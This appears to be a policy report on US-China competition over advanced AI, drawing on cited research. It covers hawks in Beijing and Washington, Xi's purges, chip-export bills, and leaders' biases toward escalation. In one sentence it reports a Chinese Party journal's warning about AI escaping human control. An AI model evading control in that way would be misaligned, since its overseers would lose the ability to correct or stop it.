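Using hawks this way helps a government avoid war, but only if the other side backs down. The United States is far stronger than the Philippines and might not back down. Beijing would then have to carry out the threat or disappoint a public it had stirred up.

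### Whether Xi could back down

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the harm to a leader's standing, at home or abroad, from backing down from a public threat or promise. Xi doesn't face voters, but a humiliating retreat could still lead to protests or give discontented officials an argument against him.

Surveys suggest the Chinese public is fairly hawkish. *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019), by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, drew on five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites and found that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish. Internet users and elites were more supportive of military strength than others. However, CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes work by the scholars Pan and Xu, who argue that many Chinese people are very patriotic but very few would support war for patriotic goals. Support for war was especially low among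 richer and better-educated people, which seems to conflict with Weiss's finding about elites, although the two groups are not the same.

Researchers also disagree about whether young people in China are more hawkish than their elders. Weiss thinks they may be. A later study challenged the idea that China's growing power had made young people hawkish. *Public Opinion in a Rising Power*, which uses a nationally representative sample, criticises that study for surveying only college students who were easy to reach.

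In *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation. His respondents were less emotional about the United States than Chinese websites and media suggest. He also finds that their hawkishness reflects conditions inside China more than pressure from outside. If so, American restraint might do little to soften Chinese opinion. Respondents in all these surveys may have given the answers they thought were safe, since they live in an authoritarian country.

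Experiments come closer to the question of whether a leader could retreat. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, used this method in China in 2015 with an imaginary conflict with Japan. The results suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure for force in four ways:

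- threatening economic sanctions instead
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- stressing what a war would cost the economy

American military threats could make the Chinese public more hostile. A threat meant to raise *c*, the expected cost of war, might therefore also make a deal politically harder for China's leaders.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on how people judge their government's threats. People disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats even when no action followed. They also thought better of restraint when the government presented it as a way to succeed later.

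Both papers suggest that Xi would have considerable room to back down in a dispute over AI. In its warnings about American chip rules, Beijing has mostly promised unspecified "countermeasures", a threat that is easy to drop. It more or less dropped one in November, when it extended the suspension of its mineral ban days after promising to respond to the new American rule on data centres.

A retreat over Taiwan could be far more damaging, because the Party has promised unification for decades and has written the possible use of force into law. None of these experiments tested such a retreat. An imaginary story also can't reproduce the anger people would feel after real deaths.

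China's past behaviour is mildly reassuring. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, studied about three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere. He argues that China tends to back down, with much fierce language, when it risks a major war, and to advance when it expects little resistance. But most of those crises involved weaker neighbours, and none involved a technology that leaders believed might decide the balance of power.

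### What the purges have done

Xi has removed senior officials on a scale not seen since Mao. Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) describes fear among officials at every level. Only 162 full members and 117 alternates of the Central Committee, the Party's body of senior officials, attended its meeting of 26 to 29 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

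At the Party's Fifth Plenum, 279 members attended, 36 fewer than a year before. Nearly a quarter of the Central Committee was absent, according to *Attendance at the Party's Fifth Plenum Hits Record Low* (Huang, 2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Huang cites a Hong Kong outlet's calculation that attendance was proportionally the lowest since China's reforms began in 1978.

The armed forces have suffered especially badly. Of the six officers who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022, five have gone, including Zhang Youxia. *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi’s Military* (Nye and Sun, 2026) counts 27 posts for full generals and admirals in the army and the armed police, only six of which have a confirmed occupant. Lieutenant generals fill about 20 of the others on an acting basis. Every officer the fallen leaders promoted is now under suspicion, which damages the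 trust the services need in order to fight together.

Nye and Sun conclude that this is an awkward time for China's army to be tested and that Xi needs the truce with Washington more than economic figures suggest, so they want Washington to press for concessions now. That could backfire if Beijing thought Washington was using the truce to keep China's army weak. In the inequality, the purges lower *p*, and they also give China a reason to wait, because its chances should improve as it rebuilds its command. Both effects make a preventive attack less likely in the next few years.

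Nye and Sun's historical comparison also points to the danger that a leader will start a war after a purge without knowing how weak his army is. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin repressed more than half of the 1,844 Soviet officers of general rank and executed at least 780. The Soviet army then suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties against Finland, a country of four million people. This supports their point about readiness, but Stalin started that war. Military weakness makes a leader cautious only if he knows about it, and few officers will want to tell him after a purge.

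Tyler Jost, a political scientist, argues in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) that such problems are common. Leaders who fear their own officials often exclude them from decisions or stop them from sharing information with one another. Doing so makes leaders safer at home but more likely to misjudge foreign rivals. Jost supports the argument with data on how governments organised security decisions after the Second World War and with cases from China, India, Pakistan and the United States. The book is about how governments organise advice, not about purges, so applying it to Xi is an extrapolation. It seems a reasonable one, because an adviser who fears prison has much the same reason to keep quiet as one whom the leader never consults.

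Bad information could distort several terms at once. Officers might hide weaknesses, which would inflate *p*. Security officials might exaggerate American hostility, since they don't risk their jobs by being too vigilant, and that would lower *V*. Xi would then hear that China can win now and will suffer later, which is the most dangerous combination.

Beijing has badly misread Washington before. Feng (2026), in *Where China sees the danger in a wounded Trump*, recalls that in 2020 Chinese leaders feared a US military strike before the American election. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say no attack was coming. Outsiders don't know who gave the leaders that idea, and the episode came before the worst of the purges.

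The purges could improve the military advice Xi gets in the long run. Corrupt officers who bought their posts had much to hide, and their replacements may be more competent. The Wilson Center paper argues that the decline of factions has on balance made the army more professional. It also argues that the change has probably secured the army's loyalty to Xi, but he evidently wasn't satisfied with that loyalty when he removed most of the commission he had chosen himself.

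### Whether hawks have gained recently

China has put growing pressure on Japan since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could lead Japanese forces to respond. Perry World House's *U.S.-China Relations in the Age of Trump* describes steady economic and military coercion, with increasingly bombastic nationalist language. China has also retaliated against American export controls faster than it did in 2022. Both the pressure on Japan and the faster retaliation could reasonably suggest a hawkish turn.

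Hawks need not have gained power for Beijing to press Japan or respond more strongly to export controls. Perry World House suggests that Beijing can press Japan with little risk because Trump is so eager for a deal with China. Czin thinks that Beijing responded weakly to export controls under Biden partly because it had not yet devised countermeasures that would work. Xi was in charge throughout the shift from weak responses to strong ones. Better countermeasures and Trump's eagerness for a deal explain the change at least as well as a new balance of opinion in Beijing.

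The purges don't show that the hawks have won either. The Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions in October. Besides generals, those expelled included Liu Jianchao, formerly the Party's chief diplomat to foreign parties; Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister; and Yi Huiman, a former head of the stock market regulator. A hawkish faction in control of the purges would be unlikely to have removed so many generals and a minister whose job was to build up Chinese industry, and a dovish one would probably have kept the diplomat. Xi seems to have chosen his targets for corruption or doubtful loyalty, regardless of their views on the United States.

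In November Yun Sun, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, argued in Foreign Affairs that China is preparing for the end of détente. RealClearPolitics' *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente* (2026) listed her essay with the line "After Trump, a hawkish backlash awaits", which seems to mean a backlash in the United States. *Trump's political humbling signals short-term gain, long-term pain for China* (Chu and Chan, 2026) also reports that Trump's successor could be less accommodating to Beijing. If that reading is right, China is preparing for hawks in Washington, which a cautious government would do even without hawks of its own. The preparations could still strengthen Chinese hawks later, because a government that expects hostility may listen more to people who predicted it.

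Confidence can look like hawkishness, but it is different. Some Chinese officials and scholars have said for years that the East is rising and the West declining. Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* says it is unclear whether Xi privately believes this or uses it to strengthen support for the Party. If he does believe it, he would have less reason for a preventive attack but might push too hard in negotiations. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Feng that Beijing could take Trump's losses in the midterm elections as proof that he needs an economic agreement more than China does.

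The next year will test how much hawks can constrain Xi. Most observers expect him to secure a fourth term at the Party congress in late 2027. Before then he has good reason to avoid a crisis that might go badly, but also to avoid looking soft. Avoiding a crisis should usually matter more to him, because he has removed so many potential rivals that few people could use a compromise against him. But if his health or authority failed, contenders for his job might compete to look tough, much as Hu's critics once gained from calling him weak.

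### Hawks and AI

Evidence that Chinese hawks influence AI policy is thin. Luo, Dai and Zhang became known for threats over islands, Taiwan and American encirclement, years before anyone in Beijing discussed superintelligence in public. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", so the armed forces clearly want AI, but that is different from arguing that China should use force or sabotage to keep America from getting it first.

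The influence of security officials and planners is easier to see. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip. The later restrictions on H200 imports show that the government sometimes puts self-reliance ahead of what Chinese AI companies want. These decisions probably slowed Chinese AI in the short term. If the government were dominated by people who thought the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest, it would more likely have bought every chip it could.

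The most dangerous argument a Chinese hawk could make is that China can still stop the American programme today but will be helpless once it succeeds. That argument is absent from public debate. The *Qiushi* warning in November was about AI escaping human control, not about American domination. But officials could be making the argument in secret, and so little of what they say reaches outsiders that its absence in public is only slightly reassuring. If a military journal or the security ministry's think tank began to publish it, with a date by which China would have to act, that would be a much stronger sign of danger than another general threatening war on television.

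## Hawks in Washington and how the two camps feed each other

American hawks on AI are easier to identify than Chinese ones because they state their positions and vote in public. Both parties have them, and in December 2026 Congress was close to passing chip restrictions they had sought for months. They propose limits on exports rather than the use of force. The greater danger is how people in each capital interpret the other's debates. Chinese commentators have treated even an American appeal to slow AI down as a move against China, and some Americans dismiss appeals for cooperation with China as a product of Chinese propaganda.

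### Who wants a harder line, and who resists

Republican committee members use the most colourful language. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). At the same event Senator Jim Banks called the contest a moral race.

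Democrats also attack Trump as too soft on China. During Xi's September visit to Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set export policy by law, so that Trump could not settle it in talks that included technology executives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an earlier example of the two parties' shared language, a 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

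Outside government, the conservative American Enterprise Institute published *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), which argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Anthropic stands out among the leading AI companies for supporting tighter chip controls.

Trump is the most powerful person on the other side. Around the Beijing summit in May, he welcomed Chinese students, supported China-linked purchases of American farmland and dismissed spying as something both countries do. Seth (2026) reported in *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* that this shocked Trump's political base. David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told Seth that turning such warmth into policy would run up against "a deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk". Treasury Secretary Scott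 Bessent belongs partly to both camps. He calls China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, but has spoken for Trump's agreements with Xi.

Chip sellers resist export controls but still describe AI as a race. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win but mean different things by it. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

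Advocates of restraint reject the race itself. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and wreck progress towards global rules on AI safety.

### The hawks' case in their own terms

The hawks' case begins with military power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, but would face a superior military equipped with AI if they refused.

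Hawks focus on chips because China is short of them. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, argued that chip controls give the United States a real advantage, citing a complaint about chip bans from DeepSeek's head. That complaint is decent evidence that the controls hurt, but it doesn't show how long the effect will last.

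Hawks also fear that China's armed forces will use American chips. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military had openly sought Nvidia's chips since 2019. Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought any. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, has long warned about smuggling and about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. He calls the suspected diversion of chips through Megaspeed "just the tip of the iceberg". Hawks see such leaks as a reason to enforce the controls better rather than abandon them.

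Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replies that a ban would surrender the Chinese market to local rivals, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. Sacks similarly would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China every reason to make its own. Events in 2026 weakened this argument. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington allowed the sales, and in the second quarter less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from H200 sales in China. If Beijing means to replace American chips whatever Washington sells, selling them will do little to keep China dependent, and withholding the H200 would do China little harm. The hawks have a stronger case for restricting the newest chips and chipmaking machines, which China would find much harder to replace.

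### After the summits and the elections

Congress moved towards tighter controls all year, regardless of what Trump and Xi said to each other. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to none. In July, two months after the Beijing summit, lawmakers added three chip measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill then stalled until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

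A scandal added momentum to the measures. Jensen Huang stepped down from Nvidia after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Nvidia later rehired him. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke on 12 November of a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports. Lawmakers were pressing for four bills, and by 9 December the House had included three in its final version of the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

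| Bill | What it would do | In the House's final defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where their advanced chips are | Yes |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Not listed |

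The Commerce Department had already restricted the renting of chips with its rule of 16 November, so the fourth bill mattered less by then.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. The Business Times attributes the different outcome in 2026 to anger at Huang, who testified in early December. The elections seem to have mattered less, since both parties supported the bills before election day. They may matter more in 2027. Republican senator Kevin Cramer already refers to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", which implies that Democrats will run the Banking Committee in the new Congress.

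According to Talking Points Memo, supporters might have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump can waive a Commerce Department rule as part of a bargain with Xi, but he can't waive an act of Congress unless the act allows it. If the AI Overwatch Act passes this month, its ban will last until at least mid-2028, covering most of Trump's remaining time in office. The older H200 would apparently remain open to negotiation.

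### Whether companies sold Washington the race

Transformer, a publication about AI, accuses technology companies of spreading the claim that the United States and China are in a race for advanced AI that only one can win, because that claim serves the companies' interests. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked the government for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

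Scale AI and Palantir warned about China while winning Pentagon contracts, worth $249 million for Scale AI and up to $10 billion for Palantir. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When Trump's administration asked for advice on its 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules.

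The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper on technology companies as power brokers by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Transformer's reporter and editor co-wrote the paper, so the two works are not independent evidence. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported think tanks that helped shape Biden's chip policy, and has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises both groups, which makes it more credible. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" that wins American companies government patronage.

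The evidence shows that companies used the race narrative and often profited from it, but not that officials would have believed something else without them. Transformer itself traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and accepts that some people who promote the narrative are sincere.

The companies also want different policies. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked Congress in September to keep the chip-tracking bill out of the defence bill. By then, senators were using the industry's slogan to justify limits on its sales. Companies helped make the narrative popular, but they can't control how politicians use it. They have probably had more influence on safety regulation, where many of them wanted the same thing, than on chip exports, where they disagree.

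### Two leaders, two home audiences

Trump and Xi each have to reach a deal with the other that people at home will also accept. Political scientists call this a two-level game. Trump has to contend with Congress and voters. Far fewer people can constrain Xi, but even he may not want to look weak to officials and nationalists.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two leaders are bargaining over how many of 100 American restrictions to suspend in return for a steady supply of Chinese minerals. Trump would suspend up to 60 and Xi would accept as few as 20, so any number from 20 to 60 would work. If Congress will tolerate no more than 30, the range shrinks to 20 to 30. This helps Trump, because he can truthfully tell Xi that he can't offer more. But if Congress will tolerate only 10, no deal is possible, even though both leaders want one. Even with Congress's limit at 30, Chinese nationalists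 could prevent a deal by making anything below 40 too embarrassing for Xi.

*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that hawks at home can also help a dovish leader, because a foreign rival may concede more to keep that leader in office and avoid a hawkish replacement. This might help explain why China extended the suspension of its mineral ban days after a new American chip rule. But the US Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so Chinese concessions could at most help a successor who shares his approach. Beijing also has to consider that the next president might abandon any agreement it makes with Trump.

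### How an appeal to slow down became a plot against China

An exchange in September 2026 shows how hawks on one side use the other side's statements as evidence. Amodei published a long letter calling on AI companies to slow progress for the sake of safety. In it, he also urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on alleged distillation of American models. On 20 September, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too. Two days later, Johnson rejected any moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its lead over China.

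On 21 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the talk of slowing down by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times then quoted experts who thought that Amodei and Johnson both wanted to contain China, even though the two disagreed about speed. One of the experts, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The Russian state outlet Sputnik International republished the article on 24 September, during Xi's state visit, as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

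This interpretation had some basis, since the letter combined a slowdown with measures against China. A Chinese official who wanted Chinese laboratories to slow down would have struggled to use the letter to argue for it. But the Global Times chose experts who suited its view, and there is no public evidence that the exchange changed Chinese policy.

American rhetoric has weakened Chinese advocates of caution before. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump released his AI plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the speaker was close to the Chinese debate.

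Something similar happens in Washington. Earlier in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centres. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

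Hostile statements can be expected to strengthen hawks abroad, but in these cases calls for caution did too, because listeners took them for tricks. That makes reassurance much harder, since a government that wants to show restraint needs someone on the other side who is willing to believe it.

### Whether hawks find it easier to make peace

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist for decades before his visit in 1972, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments that compared how people judged leaders with hawkish and dovish reputations who sought reconciliation with a foreign enemy.

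In one study, people had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a hawk who made a peace offer as a moderate. Hawks had this domestic advantage whether the diplomacy succeeded or failed, according to a summary of the study, *New Experiments Reveal Hawkdom's Surprising Domestic Edge in Foreign Policy*.

Trump's opening to Xi only partly fits this finding. He raised tariffs on China above 100% before he began to court Xi, so voters have reason to think he will fight when he wants to. That record may have helped him hold four meetings with Xi in thirteen months. But it hasn't protected his chip policy, which members of both parties attack as a giveaway. The experiments measured public opinion, whereas the resistance Trump faces is in Congress. His reputation is also less clear than Nixon's, because he calls for American dominance in AI and praises Xi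 in the same months.

In *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), Mattes and Weeks argue that hawks who make peace offers may face disadvantages with foreign audiences that offset their advantage at home. People in China could reasonably suspect that a president who once tried to force them into concessions is only pausing the pressure. The advantage at home may also depend on a country's type of government, a question that *To Agree or Not to Agree*, in *International Security*, examines. Xi doesn't need votes, so a tough reputation might help him less than it helps an American president.

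### If a less accommodating president took office

Trump's successor will take office in January 2029 and could quickly undo much of the détente. The H200 sales and the trade truce rest on executive decisions, which a new president can reverse, while any controls that Congress passes now would stay in force until they expire or Congress repeals them. A Democratic president might not soften chip policy, judging by Schumer and Warren. Both countries will have had more than three years since the 2025 truce to reduce their dependence on each other, so retaliation may hurt each of them less.

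Beijing's expectations about 2029 could affect its behaviour well before then. In the attack inequality, the prospect of harsher American policy lowers *V*, the value China expects from peace. A small drop could tip a close choice towards war only if war would do China little harm, which is implausible against a nuclear power. China would more likely respond by speeding up its chip industry, stockpiling what it still needs and pressing Trump for concessions while he can grant them.

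A hawkish president might eventually be able to strike a more durable deal. If Mattes and Weeks are right, voters would trust such a president more than a dove to make one. The president would still have to want a deal, and Beijing would have to believe the offer.

The new president's aims would probably matter more than how many chips America withheld. China's leaders could tolerate a ban on every advanced chip if the president accepted Communist Party rule. But a president who adopted Amodei's entente would be asking them to give up their system of government or face a stronger army. The fall of their government is one of the few prospects bad enough to make war with a nuclear power seem worth the risk.

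## What research shows about leaders and escalation

Individual leaders affect whether their countries fight, and common errors of judgement probably make leaders readier to use force than the facts justify. Discussing decisions with advisers doesn't seem to correct those errors. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people and from averages across many past leaders, so applying it to a contest over superintelligence requires some guesswork.

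### Whether it matters who is in charge

Research on leaders' lives has had to win back its place over the past two decades, a revival that Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020) review in *Studying Leaders and Elites*. For decades, the leading theories of war dealt with armies, economies and types of government. If those theories were complete, any American president would respond to a rising China in roughly the same way. *Why Leaders Fight* was written to show otherwise. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, thought the book "should have been unnecessary", since another German leader might not have done what Hitler did.

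It is hard to say which leaders are dangerous. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) draws on the life histories of more than 2,500 leaders, each with a risk score. Former rebels were more likely to use force in office, and so were leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. A successful rebel has taken a huge gamble and won, while a soldier who never fought is familiar with force but has not faced death in battle. Kaiser Wilhelm II had served without seeing combat, but so had Jimmy Carter, a former submarine officer whom few people would call an aggressive president.

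The risk score made much more difference in autocracies than in democracies, because fewer people can stop an autocrat. But it is a poor predictor of what any one leader will do, because wars are rare. As a hypothetical example, if a risk-prone leader had a 4% chance of starting a war in any year, twice the average leader's 2%, that leader would still have an 85% chance of starting none in four years.

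There is also a selection problem, because these leaders didn't get their experiences at random. People who join rebellions probably liked risk already. A country that expects a war may choose a tougher leader, so the leader may be a result of the danger rather than its cause. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken addressed this problem by comparing assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. They found that successful assassinations changed the intensity of small conflicts. This is good evidence that leaders matter, but it doesn't identify the traits that make them dangerous.

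*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* examines more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and finds that older leaders are generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. The pattern reverses in regimes built around one person, so judging this risk by a leader's age alone can mislead.

### Overconfidence

Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, listed the errors that psychologists had documented in recent decades and noticed that almost all of them favour hawks. A leader who listened to one hawk and one dove would tend to find the hawk more persuasive than the arguments deserved. Kahneman and Renshon offer no deep reason for this pattern and allow for exceptions.

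Overconfidence is one of the best documented of these errors. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Small business founders typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when the real figure was about a third. In a wargame with cash bonuses for winners, players ranked themselves against the others, then spent six rounds choosing whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players generally overrated themselves, and those who attacked without provocation overrated themselves most, although this difference was statistically significant only for men. The strength of the bias may also vary by culture, since Japanese people showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians in another study.

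In the attack inequality, overconfidence raises *p*, a country's estimate of its chance of winning. Kahneman and Renshon think wars generally occur when the two sides' estimates add up to more than 100%. Fearon's $100 game suggests that the total must be higher, because both sides also want to avoid the cost of fighting. If war costs each side $20, both can still find a split of the $100 they accept unless their estimates add up to more than 140%. If it costs each side $45, that threshold rises to 190%.

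Overconfidence about winning is therefore unlikely to cause a full-scale war between nuclear powers unless leaders also underestimate *c*, the cost. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera found that they often do. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* cites predictions that invading Iraq would be a "cakewalk". It also describes a Harvard Business School experiment in which negotiators who had learned about overconfidence were less overconfident and did much better. Other attempts to train people out of their biases have had mixed results.

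### How leaders read a rival's actions

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and better coordinated than it is. This may stem from what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and neglect the pressures on them. In an experiment from the 1960s, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when told that the writers had no choice of position, participants largely assumed that they meant what they had written, as did those told that the writers had chosen freely.

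The error reverses when a rival does something welcome. In interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attributed their enemies' hostile acts to character and their friendly acts to circumstances. A leader who thinks this way will see a concession as proof that pressure works, rather than as a sign of the rival's good intentions. Thinking harder about the rival's motives may not correct the error. Players of a computer game who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives became more suspicious of them, and related research found that such brooding makes people surer of their mistaken judgements.

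People also overestimate how easily others can see their intentions, so a government that means no harm may see little need to reassure others. In 1950 American-led forces drove towards the Yalu River, on China's border with North Korea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later wrote as though China must have known that the advance did not threaten it. China had warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

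People view an adversary's peace offers with the same suspicion. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians.

All these errors lower *V*, the value a country expects from later peace. But suspicion is sometimes right. Politicians who excused Hitler's conduct in the 1930s as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles should have blamed his character instead.

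### Losses and gambles

Prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with the psychologist Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and cash valued one at $3.50. In arms talks, each side would give more weight to a 10% cut in its own arsenal than to the same cut in its rival's. The effect is weaker for things people hold to trade, so a government may give up a bargaining chip fairly easily.

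People who face a loss also tend to gamble. Given a choice between losing $900 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people take the gamble, although the average loss is the same. The losing side in a war may fight on for this reason. Two rivals can even both feel that they face a loss. If one takes land from the other, it soon regards the land as its own and would see giving it back as a loss, while the former owner still wants to reverse its own loss.

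Whether prospect theory predicts an attack depends on the reference point. In the earlier example, a country expected 0.40 from war and 0.415 from peace, so it narrowly chose peace. War gave it an even chance of 0.9 (the whole prize minus 0.1 lost in fighting) or −0.1. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, in which losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains and each further loss hurts a little less than the one before.

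| What the leader regards as normal | Peace | War | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prize | Certain loss of 0.085 | Even chance of gaining 0.4 or losing 0.6 | Peace |
| The whole prize | Certain loss of 0.585 | Even chance of losing 0.1 or 1.1 | War, narrowly |

A leader who is used to equality has much to lose from war, and loss aversion makes that leader more cautious. A leader who regards dominance as normal sees any available peace as a heavy loss and would rather gamble on war. The calculation leaves out people's particular dislike of sure losses. Including it would push the second leader further towards war.

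### Reputation

Some leaders care much more than others about looking resolute. In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo traces the difference to self-monitoring, the habit of watching how others see you and adjusting your behaviour to make the right impression. She combined survey experiments, historians' ratings of American presidents, and records from the Carter, Reagan and Clinton administrations. She found that high self-monitors were more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve. Carter and Clinton were both fairly dovish, but Clinton cared more about appearances and was more willing to fight to look resolute.

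In the inequality, concern for reputation lowers the value of peace when a leader can get it only by backing down. This concern probably matters most in minor disputes, where little else is at stake. Trying to protect a reputation may also be wasted effort. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that governments judge a threat by the threatening country's power and interests at the time, and pay little attention to whether it carried out its past threats.

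### The sense of power

*Hawks Become Us*, which draws on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, links the feeling that one's country is stronger than another to more hawkish views, though strength might be expected to make countries feel safer and so less hawkish.

Being stronger than a rival can also make the rival seem more threatening. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All were told there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them, but those whose country was much more powerful than the neighbour rated the threat higher than those whose country was equally powerful. The difference was small, but the usual theory predicts that people leading the stronger country would feel less threatened.

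The powerful group was also more supportive of attacking the neighbour's nuclear sites. That is less surprising, because their attack had a 90% chance of success, compared with 10% for the other group's. In a similar experiment with 1,434 Americans in 2024, power again increased both suspicion and support for an attack.

In a 2020 survey of 245 members of Russia's elite, those who thought Russian power had grown saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. This is only a correlation, and people who already feared them may have paid more attention to Russia's rearmament.

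If the finding holds, a sense of power raises *p* and lowers *V*. The finding would also complicate the theory of preventive attack, in which the declining country is the one that feels afraid, because a rising country could feel threatened too.

### Whether groups correct their leaders

Leaders rarely decide alone, and a group might catch one person's mistakes. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments that compared individuals with groups. They examined three biases:

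- **Reactive devaluation:** thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it, as with the Israeli peace plan.
- **Risk seeking in losses:** gambling to avoid a certain loss.
- **Intentionality bias:** assuming that harm was deliberate.

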